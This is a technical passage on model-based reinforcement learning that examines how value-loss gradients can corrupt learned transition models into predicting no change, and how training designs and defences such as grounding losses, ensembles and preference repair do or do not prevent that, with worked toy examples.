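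The policy should stay frozen at first, and both copies should train on the same recorded transitions in the same order. Otherwise the copy with the worse model might wait more, record more static transitions and end up with worse data. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil examined MBPO's model, they similarly fed it the stored experience of a successful SAC agent bit by bit, so that a failing policy couldn't affect the data.

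MuZero would be an awkward agent for this experiment, because without the value gradient only the reward and policy losses would train its transitions. The random 20-state problems of Farquhar and colleagues suit the experiment better, because their likelihood-trained model can learn without the value loss. The model's learned table also includes predictions for actions the policy never takes.

The closest precedent is the value-aware variant that Tomar and colleagues tested. It added a value loss and removed the loss that had tied the model to real observations, so either change could explain its lower scores.

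A third copy, trained with value gradients of the usual size but computed from values shuffled among the states, would help to interpret the result. Extra gradients can disturb training simply by being noisy, and optimisers such as Adam adjust their steps to the size of all the gradients together. If the third copy collapses just as often, the content of the values isn't the cause. If all three copies collapse, the data, the scaling or the model's capacity would be more likely causes. Recording which states the model wrongly predicts would also help, since value errors might corrupt the transitions without favouring the current state.

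Switching off the gradient after a collapse is a weaker test. If the rate falls, the value loss was probably sustaining the false predictions. If it doesn't, the value loss may still have caused them, because an agent that only waits records nothing that would correct the model's prediction for *go*.

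## Which training designs keep values from corrupting the dynamics?

Blocking the value gradient is a useful experiment and also the simplest way to protect a transition model. Many agents already train this way. Others let value errors change the model but add a grounding loss to counteract their effect.

| Design | What can change the transition model | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model while the policy learns | Mainly prediction losses | The model spends capacity on details that don't matter to the task |
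| Train jointly with a grounding loss | Prediction and value losses | The designer has to balance the losses, and grounding works only where there are data |
| Finish the model, then train policies | Prediction losses, before policy learning starts | The data must already cover what the policies will need |
| Share parameters between model and policy | Prediction and policy losses | Each loss can damage what the other has taught the network |

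No one appears to have compared these designs by counting false self-transitions. The arguments for each design rely on where its gradients go and on indirect evidence such as scores.

### Freezing the model while the policy learns

Suppose a robot throws a ball, and the distance in metres is twice the effort. The robot has learned this rule correctly, and its target is 3 metres away. With an effort of 1, the rule predicts 2 metres. An optimiser can close the gap by raising the effort or by changing the factor of 2 in the rule. If gradient descent adjusts both with a learning rate of 0.1, it settles on an effort of about 1.37 and a factor of about 2.18. The rule then predicts 3 metres, but the ball lands at 2.75. If the factor is frozen, gradient descent raises the effort to 1.5 and the ball lands on target.

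Freezing a model keeps its rule fixed, but the error still passes back through the rule to the effort, which is how the robot learns to throw harder. A stop-gradient around the model's output would block that error.

This arrangement goes back at least to 1990, when Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* described two recurrent networks, a model and a controller. The model learned to predict everything the controller would sense next, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals that served as rewards. In the sequential version, the model learned first, from random interactions, and its weights then stayed fixed while the controller learned. In the parallel version, both networks learned at once.

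Even in the parallel version, prediction errors changed only the model's weights, and errors in pain and pleasure changed only the controller's. Schmidhuber worried about other problems with parallel learning. The model might be wrong, or it might forget parts of the environment that the controller no longer visited. The two networks could also reach a "deadlock", in which the controller keeps repeating one action because of an error in the model, and the model never learns what the alternatives do. An agent that waits forever and never tries *go* is in the same position. As remedies, he suggested learning how random the actions should be, and giving extra reward when the model's predictions fail. The sequential version starts by learning from random actions, but it fails if the environment later changes much.

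One extension in the same paper did add values to the model, by training its pain outputs to predict the discounted sum of future pain. Their error is then a Bellman residual. In the fully connected network that the paper describes, these outputs share weights with the outputs that predict the other senses. A value error could therefore have changed the sensory predictions, although those were also trained on their own prediction error. The paper reports good results in balancing a pole but doesn't report what happened to the sensory predictions.

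Michael Jordan and Robert Jacobs argued in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling* that a forward model, which predicts the outcome of a command, can often be learned separately from the controller because it depends on the system under control and not on the controller's goal. In *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, Jordan and Rumelhart (1991) used learned models to train a controller to produce desired outcomes through an unknown system. Their longer 1992 paper passes the error in the outcome back through the forward model to train the controller, leaving the model unchanged.

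Schmidhuber, citing Jordan, notes that the model doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. If the robot learns from where the ball really lands, it can still use a factor of 2.18 to work out that it should throw harder when the ball falls short. A collapsed model predicts the same outcome for every effort, so the robot couldn't use it to work out whether to throw harder or softer.

The Dreamer agents apply the idea to latent states. The original 2019 agent repeatedly collects experience, trains the model on recorded sequences, and trains the policy and value function on imagined rollouts. The policy's gradient passes through the model, but the model's weights are frozen during policy and value updates. The model still learns from new data in its own training step. DreamerV2 follows the same rule in Atari games.

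DreamerV3 adds protection against latent states becoming trivial, which freezing doesn't prevent. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the dynamics model's predicted distribution over the next latent state and the distribution the encoder produces once it receives the next image. It puts ten times as much weight on changing the dynamics model as on changing the encoder. Once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), it stops affecting training, so the agent gains nothing by making its latent states even easier to predict. A reconstruction loss also helps keep the latent states from becoming trivial.

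Values can still influence DreamerV3's latent representation, because the agent also trains its value function on recorded sequences, where reward and value errors can shape that representation. An ablation that blocked either those gradients or the reconstruction gradients showed that the agent's performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients. The ablation compared scores, so it doesn't show how either signal affected the transitions.

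Dreamer 4 (2025) learns to play Minecraft from recordings. It first trains a large transformer to predict the video, then adds a policy and a reward predictor. It then improves the policy on the transformer's simulated gameplay, updating only the policy and value outputs. The part of the network that predicts the video gets no input from the part that holds the current task, so the predictions depend on the agent's actions but not on its goal. The agent collected diamonds without practising in the real game.

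The drawback of training the model only on prediction losses is that they don't weight errors by how much they matter to the task. In a 64 by 64 pixel image, a ball 4 pixels wide covers about 0.4% of the area. A model that freezes the ball and predicts everything else correctly has a tiny reconstruction error, even if the whole game depends on the ball. A model can therefore learn to predict no change for small objects even when values don't influence its training. Training it partly on value error is one way to make mistakes about those objects count more.

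### How strong does the grounding have to be?

In the wait/go example, the value loss is lowest when the model predicts that *go* leads back to s. Suppose the agent has also recorded some real attempts at *go*. Let q be the model's probability that *go* reaches G. The value loss on the average prediction is (0.99q)², and the likelihood loss on a recorded *go* is −log q. If the likelihood loss has a weight of β, the model minimises

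(0.99q)² − β log q

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.96q = β/q, so q = √(β/1.96), capped at 1.

Agents with latent states often use a squared distance instead of a likelihood. If s is at 0 and G is at 1 on a line, the value rises evenly between them, and the model predicts the point z for *go*, then minimising (0.99z)² + β(1 − z)² gives z = β/(0.98 + β).

| Grounding weight β | Chance of reaching G, likelihood loss | Predicted position, squared distance |
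|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 1.96 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.95 |

With a likelihood loss, a weight of 1.96 is enough to restore the correct prediction. With a squared distance, the prediction gets closer to G as the weight grows but never reaches it. Near G the distance loss is almost flat, while the value loss still pulls the prediction towards s.

The weight β depends on both the designer's setting and how often the agent has tried *go*. Suppose the designer weights both losses equally and every update applies the value loss to an imagined *go*, but only 2% of the recorded transitions from s are real attempts at *go*. The effective β is 0.02, and the model gives G a probability of 0.10. If the agent has never tried *go*, β is 0 and the grounding loss has no effect.

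The weight needed for a correct prediction also depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the value loss by 100, so the weight needed rises from 1.96 to 196. A weight that is large enough for one task could therefore be too small for another with larger rewards, unless the agent rescales its values.

These calculations are for a toy problem in which the value loss pushes the model away from the true dynamics. The best-known agents of this type apply their value losses only to recorded transitions, so their grounding loss mainly compensates for a value loss that provides little gradient.

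### Agents that combine value and grounding losses

EfficientZero (2021) adapts MuZero to learn from little data and adds a loss on the latent state. It encodes the actual next observation, applies a stop-gradient to the result, and trains the model's predicted latent state to point in a similar direction. The model still learns from rewards, values and search policies, as in MuZero.

On the Atari benchmark limited to 100,000 steps, removing this consistency loss cut EfficientZero's average score by more than half, a larger drop than removing either of its other main additions caused. The ablation shows that the loss helps when rewards are too few to train a model well, but not whether the model without it predicted no change, since a poor encoder or random errors could lower the score just as much. Like other latent losses, this one stays low for a model that copies slowly changing latents.

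TD-MPC2 gives its latent error a default weight of 20, and its reward and value errors 0.1 each. The errors are on different scales, so the ratio of 200 doesn't correspond directly to β. The policy has its own loss, which doesn't change the model. The latent error lets the encoder leave out relevant details as well as irrelevant ones, so the reward and value errors are still useful.

Byravan, Springenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Imagined Value Gradients*, let values into the dynamics on purpose. They trained a simulated robot arm to lift and stack blocks, using images from two cameras and the positions of its own joints. Their model had four losses with equal weight:

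- The predicted latent state must contain enough information to redraw the real observation.
- It must also match the encoding of that observation.
- It must give the right reward.
- It must give the right value.

The gradient of the value loss passes through the transition model and into the encoder. But the target uses the observed reward and a target network's value for the real next observation, so the model can't lower the loss just by making its predictions consistent with each other. Importance weights correct for the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the old data.

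The transition model outputs a change and adds it to the current latent state, so an output of zero leaves the state unchanged. Byravan and colleagues found that this worked much better than predicting the next latent state directly. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that direct prediction worked better for MBPO in tasks where MBPO had failed, so neither choice seems better in all cases.

The agent learned to stack blocks about twice as fast as two agents without a model, though it learned to lift them no faster. One ablation varied the length of the imagined rollouts used to train the policy. The agent learned more slowly at a length of 0, where the model's losses only helped train the encoder, than at a length of 5, so the rollouts themselves were useful. A transition model that ignored actions could hardly have helped in this way.

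The team also copied the encoder, transition model and decoder to new tasks, and trained the policy, value function and reward predictor from scratch. With a model from an agent that had stacked the blue block, a new agent learned to lift the red one about twice as fast as an agent trained entirely from scratch. The transition model had evidently kept information that was useful beyond the first task, although the copied networks continued to learn on the second.

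A harder task required the arm to move both blocks to fixed positions. A model trained on a single task failed at this, and only a model trained on five tasks worked. Byravan and colleagues suggest that the failures came from the sparse reward, and five tasks also produce more varied data, so the result does not establish that the values of one task had narrowed the single-task model.

None of the ablations removed any of the four model losses. The experiments therefore show that values can train the dynamics without ruining them when three other losses also apply, but they don't show which of those losses was necessary or whether the value gradient improved the model. Keeping the decoder also retains part of Dreamer's disadvantage, because the latent state still has to describe the whole scene.

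### Finishing the model before policy learning starts

A designer can finish training the model before training the policy, instead of alternating between them. *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2025) trained one model on recordings from many robot-control tasks, then trained a separate policy for each task inside it. The model used TD-MPC2's encoder, dynamics and reward predictor. Its loss kept TD-MPC2's latent and reward errors but had no value term. Each policy learned from imagined rollouts of 16 steps, and its gradient passed through the model while the model's weights stayed fixed.

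On a set of 80 tasks, PWM earned up to 27% more reward than TD-MPC2, even though TD-MPC2 plans before every action and PWM doesn't. Training each policy took less than ten minutes. This comparison isn't enough to tell whether keeping values out of the model helped, because PWM also trained on longer rollouts, used a different policy gradient and had a separate policy for every task. When Georgiev and colleagues trained one policy for 30 tasks at once, it did poorly, so the separate policies were essential.

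PWM was also tested on five simulated walking robots, one at a time, with the world model still training on new experience instead of frozen. It reached a higher average reward than TD-MPC2 on all five, although both started from the same pretrained models. PWM was also compared with SHAC, which has perfect dynamics because it passes gradients through the real simulator. PWM scored higher than SHAC on three robots and lower on two, with large differences between runs.

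How can a learned model do better than the real dynamics? Georgiev and colleagues explain it with a ball thrown towards a wall. The ball either sticks to the wall or clears it, so the distance jumps at a certain angle. They trained two small networks to predict the distance from the angle, and then used gradient descent to look for the best angle:

| Model | Prediction error | Shortfall from the best distance |
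|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 16.85 |
| More accurate network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| Smoother network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

Gradient descent follows the local slope, and the true function's local slope does not reflect the jump. The smoother network rounds off the jump, so its slope leads towards a better angle. This makes it more useful for this kind of search, even though its predictions are worse.

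The team found a similar pattern with a four-legged robot. More heavily regularised models had higher losses but led to better final policies, and the team concluded that designers should build world models for policy learning rather than accuracy. This evidence is weaker than the ball example because the loss includes distances in latent space. The models had different output functions, so their latents may have had different scales, and a lower latent loss might not mean a more accurate prediction of the robot.

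Another of their experiments shows that accuracy still matters. They trained the same kind of model for 50,000, 100,000 or 250,000 updates, froze it, and trained policies inside it. PWM needed the better-trained models to earn high rewards. Smoothness helps only if the model's slope points the policy toward better actions. A model that always predicts no change is perfectly smooth, but its output has no slope with respect to the action, so a policy could learn from it only through the predicted rewards.

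This design depends heavily on its data. For the walking robots, the recordings came from policies of every quality, from near-zero reward to the best that SHAC achieved. The model could not have learned what *go* does from recordings of an agent that only waited. Georgiev and colleagues list as limitations that the method needs large amounts of existing data and a new policy trained for every task. Their model doesn't use capacity on pixels, because the tasks provide joint angles and similar measurements, but it still has to predict all the tasks at once.

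### Sharing one network between the policy and the model

A language agent is a large language model that reads a description of a situation, writes an action, and reads the environment's response. The same network can also learn to predict that response, which makes it a world model. Sharing parameters between the two roles seems to risk the problem in Zhu and colleagues' bandit, where the optimiser raises the predicted return by changing the model instead of the behaviour.

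*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem because its method, PaW, never computes a return from the model's predictions. The agent learns from the rewards it receives for attempting tasks in the real environment. The policy loss applies only to the tokens (pieces of text that the network processes) in the action, and the prediction loss applies only to those in the environment's real reply. The network processes text from left to right, so it can't use the reply when it chooses the preceding action. As a result, no gradient pushes the network toward a false prediction for the sake of making a value look right.

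Both losses still change the same parameters, and either can do damage by accident. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tested what happens when prediction training comes first, using ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The original model succeeded 13.0% of the time. Training it to predict the exact text of the game's next reply lowered its success rate to 2.8%, while training it with a loss that rewarded predictions with the right meaning raised the rate to 32.6%. After reinforcement learning on the tasks, the two models reached 80.4% and 87.9% respectively, compared with 81.0% without any prediction training.

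PaW trains on both losses at once and limits the prediction loss in three ways. The first is the choice of data. For each update, Lu and colleagues measure how uncertain the policy was about each action, and train prediction only on the 75% of transitions where it was most uncertain. They argue that the network learns more from the environment's responses to these actions than to routine ones. This could make the model less likely to ignore actions, but the data still lacks the outcomes of actions the agent never tried.

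PaW also changes the loss for each token, because replies contain unpredictable text, such as product codes in an online shop. If the network gives the correct token a probability of p, the usual loss is −log p, while PaW uses 1 − p. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to that token's logit has a size of 0.999 for an almost unpredictable token with p = 0.001, and 0.8 for a token with p = 0.2. With PaW's loss, the sizes are 0.001 and 0.16, so the product code has little effect on training. PaW also stops training on a token once its probability is above 0.2.

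The prediction loss for each group of attempts is multiplied by 1 minus the ratio of the group's average return to the maximum return. This weight falls from 1 when every attempt fails to 0 when every attempt succeeds.

With a small language model and GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, the success rates were:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
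|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With PaW, fixed prediction weight | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| With PaW, usual loss −log p | 68.5% | 57.2% |

WebShop is a simulated online shop. The last row is lower than GRPO alone, so predicting every detail of the replies made the agent worse. Irrelevant detail is again the problem, and here it harms the policy directly because the policy shares the network. With a larger model, the gain in ALFWorld was 3 points, less than the variation between runs. The biggest gain came from a different model that had almost never succeeded in WebShop, where PaW raised its success rate from 4.0% to 62.2%. That model could learn from the replies before it had earned any rewards.

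Lu and colleagues report that the prediction loss fell during training, but they don't test whether the predictions respond correctly to a change of action. The agent doesn't use its predictions to choose actions, so it could succeed with a poor model. PaW's loss would also tie a planning agent's predictions only weakly to what actually happens. If a model gave G a probability of 0.001 after *go*, training on a real *go* would barely change that probability, and would stop changing it once it passed 0.2. A planner would need a loss that corrects confident mistakes more strongly, such as the usual −log p, but that loss made the policy worse in PaW's ablation.

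## Do the usual defences against model exploitation help here?

Most defences against bad world models try to stop a policy from exploiting overly optimistic predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber's noisier version of Doom was an early example. A collapsed model is just as wrong, but the policy may have nothing to exploit because every action looks equally useless.

### When two models rank policies in opposite orders

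*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by comparing two transition models, T and T′, on the same task. Write J(π) for the expected discounted return of a policy π. The models are exploitable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies both

J(π) > J(π′) under T, and J(π′) > J(π) under T′

Under this definition, the policy that is worse in the real environment T scores higher in the learned model T′. The earlier corridor model, which wrongly predicted that waiting in A leads to G, fits the definition because waiting scores higher than stepping in that model.

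The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable. It calls a model trivial if all policies have the same return in it, and calls two models equivalent if they rank all policies alike. Any two non-trivial models that aren't equivalent are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions. Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the result also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best. The theorem doesn't cover finite lists of policies, but the paper gives no general condition that makes such a list safe.

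The proof uses small changes to the policy. If some change raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after the change form an exploiting pair. If no such change exists in the open subset, the two returns rise and fall together there. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere, and the two models must rank all policies in the same order.

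Some reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore calls two models ε-exploitable if both differences in return are larger than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the models' predictions for any state and action. (This distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no outcome in common.) No reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

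H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this safe horizon is 11, which allows a discount of about 0.909. At a discount of 0.99, the horizon is 100, and the same model error could permit a reversal of almost 50 out of a maximum return of 100.

### Why a collapsed model can count as unexploitable

Suppose rewards depend only on the state and the model predicts that every action leaves the state unchanged. As before, the predicted return from a state s is then R(s)/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does. All policies therefore have the same predicted return, which makes the model trivial. It never ranks the worse of two policies higher, so it counts as unexploitable, but a planner can't use it to choose between policies.

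This consequence follows from the definition, but the paper doesn't discuss self-transitions. Its example of a trivial model has three states and two actions with identical effects. The model's predictions differ from the true ones by up to 0.40, but the largest reversal is 0.

The safe horizon gives a different impression of a collapsed model. In a deterministic environment, a false self-transition has δ = 1, and the formula reduces to H = 1 + ε. At γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10, so ε = 9 and the guarantee excludes only reversals larger than 9, out of a highest possible return of 10. The formula allows for the worst model at a given distance, but a trivial model is the least harmful one by this measure.

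A policy can still exploit a collapsed model if rewards depend on the action. In the four-cell corridor, suppose the agent is equally likely to start in A, B or C, and the collapsed model correctly predicts a reward of 1 for stepping from C. One policy always steps in A and B, and steps nine times out of ten in C. Another steps only in C. Their real average returns are 0.89 and 0.33. In the model, an agent that starts in C stays there and can collect the reward repeatedly, so the average returns are 3.0 and 3.3, and the worse policy gets the higher return.

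Partial collapse is also exploitable, even if rewards depend only on the state. Suppose the model predicts that each action has its real effect with probability 1 − α and otherwise changes nothing. Rearranging the Bellman equation shows that policies then have the same ranking as in the real environment with a lower discount:

γ′ = γ(1 − α)/(1 − γα)

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.9, γ′ is 0.908, so the agent becomes short-sighted. It should prefer a reward of 2 that is 20 steps away to a reward of 1 that is one step away, because their values discounted by γ are 1.64 and 0.99. Discounted by γ′, the values are 0.29 and 0.91, so it prefers the smaller reward. Its preference between the two disappears only as α approaches 1.

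### Shortening the imagined rollouts

MBPO limits exploitation by starting each imagined rollout from a recorded state and following the model for only a few steps. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, a 5-step rollout stays correct 95% of the time, but a 100-step rollout stays correct only 37% of the time.

Short rollouts protect against errors that build up over many steps, but a false self-transition is wrong at the first step. A completely collapsed model that starts in state B predicts B at every step, so shortening the rollout only removes repetitions of the same error. MBPO's scaling failures, which mainly affected its predicted rewards, also occurred despite its short rollouts.

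The real transitions that MBPO mixes into its training offer more protection. In Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's experiments, the model generated 95% of each batch. If such a model had collapsed and the real 5% covered the same actions, one in twenty value updates for an action would use its real effect. This is the partial collapse above with α = 0.95, and at γ = 0.99 the effective discount would be 0.83. A reward 20 steps away would be worth 2.5% of the same reward now, compared with 82% in the real environment, but the agent would still have a reason to move towards it. If the agent had never tried the useful action, the real data would not help.

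### Penalising uncertain predictions

Two other methods, MOPO and MOReL, learn from a fixed dataset and try to keep the policy away from predictions that the data don't support. As *RENEW* explains, MOPO lowers the predicted return where the members of an ensemble disagree. An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task from different starting weights. In simple form, the policy learns from the reward

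r(s, a) − λ × disagreement(s, a)

MOReL stops a rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold and sends the agent to an absorbing state with a low reward. Every action in that state leaves the agent there, and the designer adds the state to make the policy avoid it.

MOPO and MOReL can both be worked through by hand in the wait/go example, where waiting is worth 0, V(G) = 1 and V(s) = 0. Suppose an ensemble has five members, and some predict that *go* leads to G while the others predict that it leads back to s. Their disagreement is the standard deviation of the predicted positions, with s at 0 and G at 1. The table uses λ = 1 for MOPO and a threshold of 0.3 for MOReL.

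| Members predicting G | Disagreement | Average worth of *go* | Worth after MOPO's penalty | Choice with MOPO | Choice with MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie | Tie |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.40 | −0.09 | Wait | Wait |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.39 | Go | Wait |
| 5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Go | Go |

When all five members have collapsed, neither defence has any effect. When only some have, the average prediction still favours *go*, but the penalty can make the agent wait. This caution is reasonable when *go* might be dangerous and the agent can't test it, but it produces the same behaviour as the collapse and doesn't correct the model.

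*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) gives the usual reason for trusting disagreement. The ensemble members are initialised differently and see the data in a different order, so their predictions differ for unfamiliar inputs and become more alike once they train on those inputs. Agreement therefore shows that the members have had similar training. If that training did not come from the environment, they might all make the same mistake, so their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

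Training every member on the same false value signal could make them agree too. Suppose one member gives *go* a 0.9 chance of reaching G and another gives it 0.1. The value loss from the wait/go example, with the same learning rate of 0.1, reduces each probability by about a fifth at every update. After 20 updates the probabilities are 0.011 and 0.001, so the two members nearly agree on a wrong prediction.

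No experiment appears to have tested this argument with false self-transitions. The argument also depends on the world having only two states. In a larger world, the members could satisfy the same value loss by predicting different states of equal value. The problem would then show up only if we compared the states they predicted, because they would agree on the value.

A designer could avoid the shared signal by training the ensemble only on recorded transitions, with no value loss. If the data include *go*, the ensemble's members should agree on G, and comparing them with the main model would expose its false prediction. Without such data, the members might still disagree, which would at least show that the effect of *go* is unknown.

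### Does disagreement reveal errors in trained models?

The closest experimental evidence concerns the Dreamer family. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer-style models on four simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. They then trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state, and measured uncertainty over 50-step imagined rollouts by how much these networks disagreed.

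Disagreement tracked uncertainty about a single step well, but not the error that built up over a rollout. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, the latent model tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The extra networks' predictions agreed there, even as the imagined robot's motion moved further from the real robot's under the same actions. If the familiar states had high rewards, the model also overestimated the return. By contrast, an ensemble that predicted joint positions and speeds directly became unstable in unfamiliar states, and its disagreement rose with its error.

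Berger and colleagues caution that their pictures of this drift are qualitative. The imagined robots also kept moving, so this was not a collapse to self-transitions, and the study didn't test whether value errors caused the drift. It does show that a model can make wrong predictions with high confidence because those predictions have returned to familiar states. A false self-transition from a familiar state would never leave those states.

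Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, reports a similar limit for DreamerV3, where disagreement ranked errors near the training data but became less reliable further away. The study also measured the effects of changing an action in a simulated running task. Three LeWorldModel checkpoints predicted the effects on speed less accurately than a prediction of no effect, so a collapsed model would have scored better. The models responded to the action, but the part of the response that mattered for speed was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and pointed in almost the wrong direction.

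Accurate reward predictions don't rule out such errors either. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on the running task and found that agents got lower returns when their models were worse at predicting task-relevant quantities, although the error in predicted rewards stayed small at every size. The largest model had some of the best reward predictions, but the worst predictions of the task-relevant quantities and a very low return. This is only a correlation across five related models on one task.

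### Caution and missing data

A cautious policy can keep a model wrong by avoiding the experience that would correct it. In *Beyond Conservatism*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between which predictions an agent can safely use and which data it should collect next. They prove that a model's small error in the states a policy visits does not, in general, bound its error in states the policy rarely or never reaches.

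Their remedy, for agents that learn by imitating an expert, is a second policy that explores during training. In a 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps, in short bursts, and the cautious policy acts for the rest. The explorer receives a bonus for disagreement, multiplied by a score for whether the cautious policy could return to expert-like behaviour. The team reports better imitation from the same amount of real experience in locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks.

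This bonus would have the same weakness as a penalty against a shared collapse. If all the members predict that *go* does nothing, their disagreement is 0, and so is the bonus. The recovery score is also calculated by the model, and a collapsed model would predict that the agent never leaves its current state. Taking random actions would be less efficient in most tasks, but it doesn't depend on the model. An explorer that chose between *wait* and *go* by flipping a coin would probably find G within a few steps.

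### Asking which prediction looks more realistic

*RENEW* tries to repair the model without collecting new transitions. A judge sees two imagined transitions and picks the more physically realistic one. The training then makes the chosen transition more likely, using the same formula that language-model developers use to learn from human preferences:

P(first is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

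Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the two transitions. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.01 that stepping from B leads to C, and 0.99 that it leads back to B. If the judge prefers C, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.01, so the loss is 4.6. A recorded step from B to C would give the same loss, so a single comparison can strongly penalise a false self-transition.

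Learning a whole model this way takes many labels. In small puzzle environments, training from scratch took about 1 million labels to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions, though on a 5 by 5 sliding-tile puzzle the million labels did far better. Correcting an existing model took fewer labels. The researchers trained models on 500 transitions from a maze and then corrected them with 1,600 labels. On 20 by 20 mazes, the share of transitions predicted correctly rose from 87.9% to 94.9%. RENEW picks most of its questions from states where an ensemble disagrees, but picking them at random also raised the accuracy, to 93.2%, so most of the gain on these mazes came from the labels themselves.

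The judge in these experiments was a program that knew the true next state and preferred whichever prediction was closer to it, so it would always choose C over B. A person might not, because a still picture breaks no physical law. According to the paper, people should notice objects that pass through walls or vanish, but an agent that stays put does neither. To see the mistake, a person would have to know which action the agent took and that nothing was in its way.

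The judge may have nothing to choose between, because RENEW takes the candidates from the model's own predictions. The repair experiments used four candidates per question. If the model gives C a probability of 0.01, there is a 96% chance that all four show the agent staying in B, and the program then discards the tie. A fully collapsed model would never produce a useful pair. If all the models in the ensemble had collapsed together, the method would also ask few questions about the affected states.

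A related problem appeared in two tasks with continuous states, a car on a hill and a two-link pendulum. Candidates from the same model were often nearly identical, which made the labels less informative. With two candidates per question, randomly chosen questions worked better in these tasks than questions chosen by disagreement.

Adding the true outcome to the candidates would fix this, but anyone who has the true outcome could use it to train the model directly. It would be easier to add artificial candidates, such as one with the agent a cell further on, so that the judge could reject the prediction that nothing moved. The paper doesn't test this, or report how many of the corrected errors were false self-transitions.

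### Checking only the actions that look promising

Dual-Frontier, the method of Zhu and colleagues, checks individual decisions instead of the whole model. It compares a proposed behaviour with a reference behaviour, such as what the agent would have done anyway, and computes

T = S − B − ξ

S is the proposal's estimated advantage in the model, B bounds the model's error for this comparison, and ξ bounds the error from estimating the advantage with a limited number of rollouts. The agent accepts the proposal only if T is above zero. If S is larger than ξ but no larger than B + ξ, the agent collects evidence about the model. If S is no larger than ξ, it defers the proposal.

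This is how the rule would treat *go* in the wait/go example, with ξ = 0.05:

| Predicted outcome of *go* | S | B | T | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, with a tight error bound | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.64 | Go |
| G, with a loose error bound | 0.99 | 1.50 | −0.56 | Collect evidence |
| s | 0 | 1.50 | −1.55 | Defer |

In the last row, the model could be badly wrong, and B allows for that, but the method doesn't investigate because it predicts no gain. The agent therefore keeps waiting, and the model gets no new data. The rule is working as intended, since it is only meant to prevent harmful changes from being accepted and can still miss good ones.

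Zhu and colleagues use a model of this kind in their proof, mentioned earlier, that watching an agent can't reveal why it fails. The model predicts that all three actions in the starting state lead to the same worthless state, so all the predicted advantages are 0. They don't apply their acceptance rule to this example, but the rule would defer every proposal.

The experiments mostly show how well the rule rejects bad advice. In small artificial worlds, it reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.1% to 0.3%. In a function-calling benchmark, a language agent succeeded 69.1% of the time alone, 22.5% when it always followed a world model's suggested revisions, and 78.1% when the rule filtered them. A world model that never predicted a benefit would have left the agent at 69.1%.

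An audit that Zhu and colleagues describe for small environments would work better against a collapse. It tries every action in every state a fixed number of times and compares the results with the model's predictions. The number of tries grows with the number of states and actions, so the audit isn't practical for a robot with a camera. But the model's predictions don't affect which actions the audit tries, and in the four-cell corridor it would need only six tries, one for each action in A, B and C, to expose all three false self-transitions.
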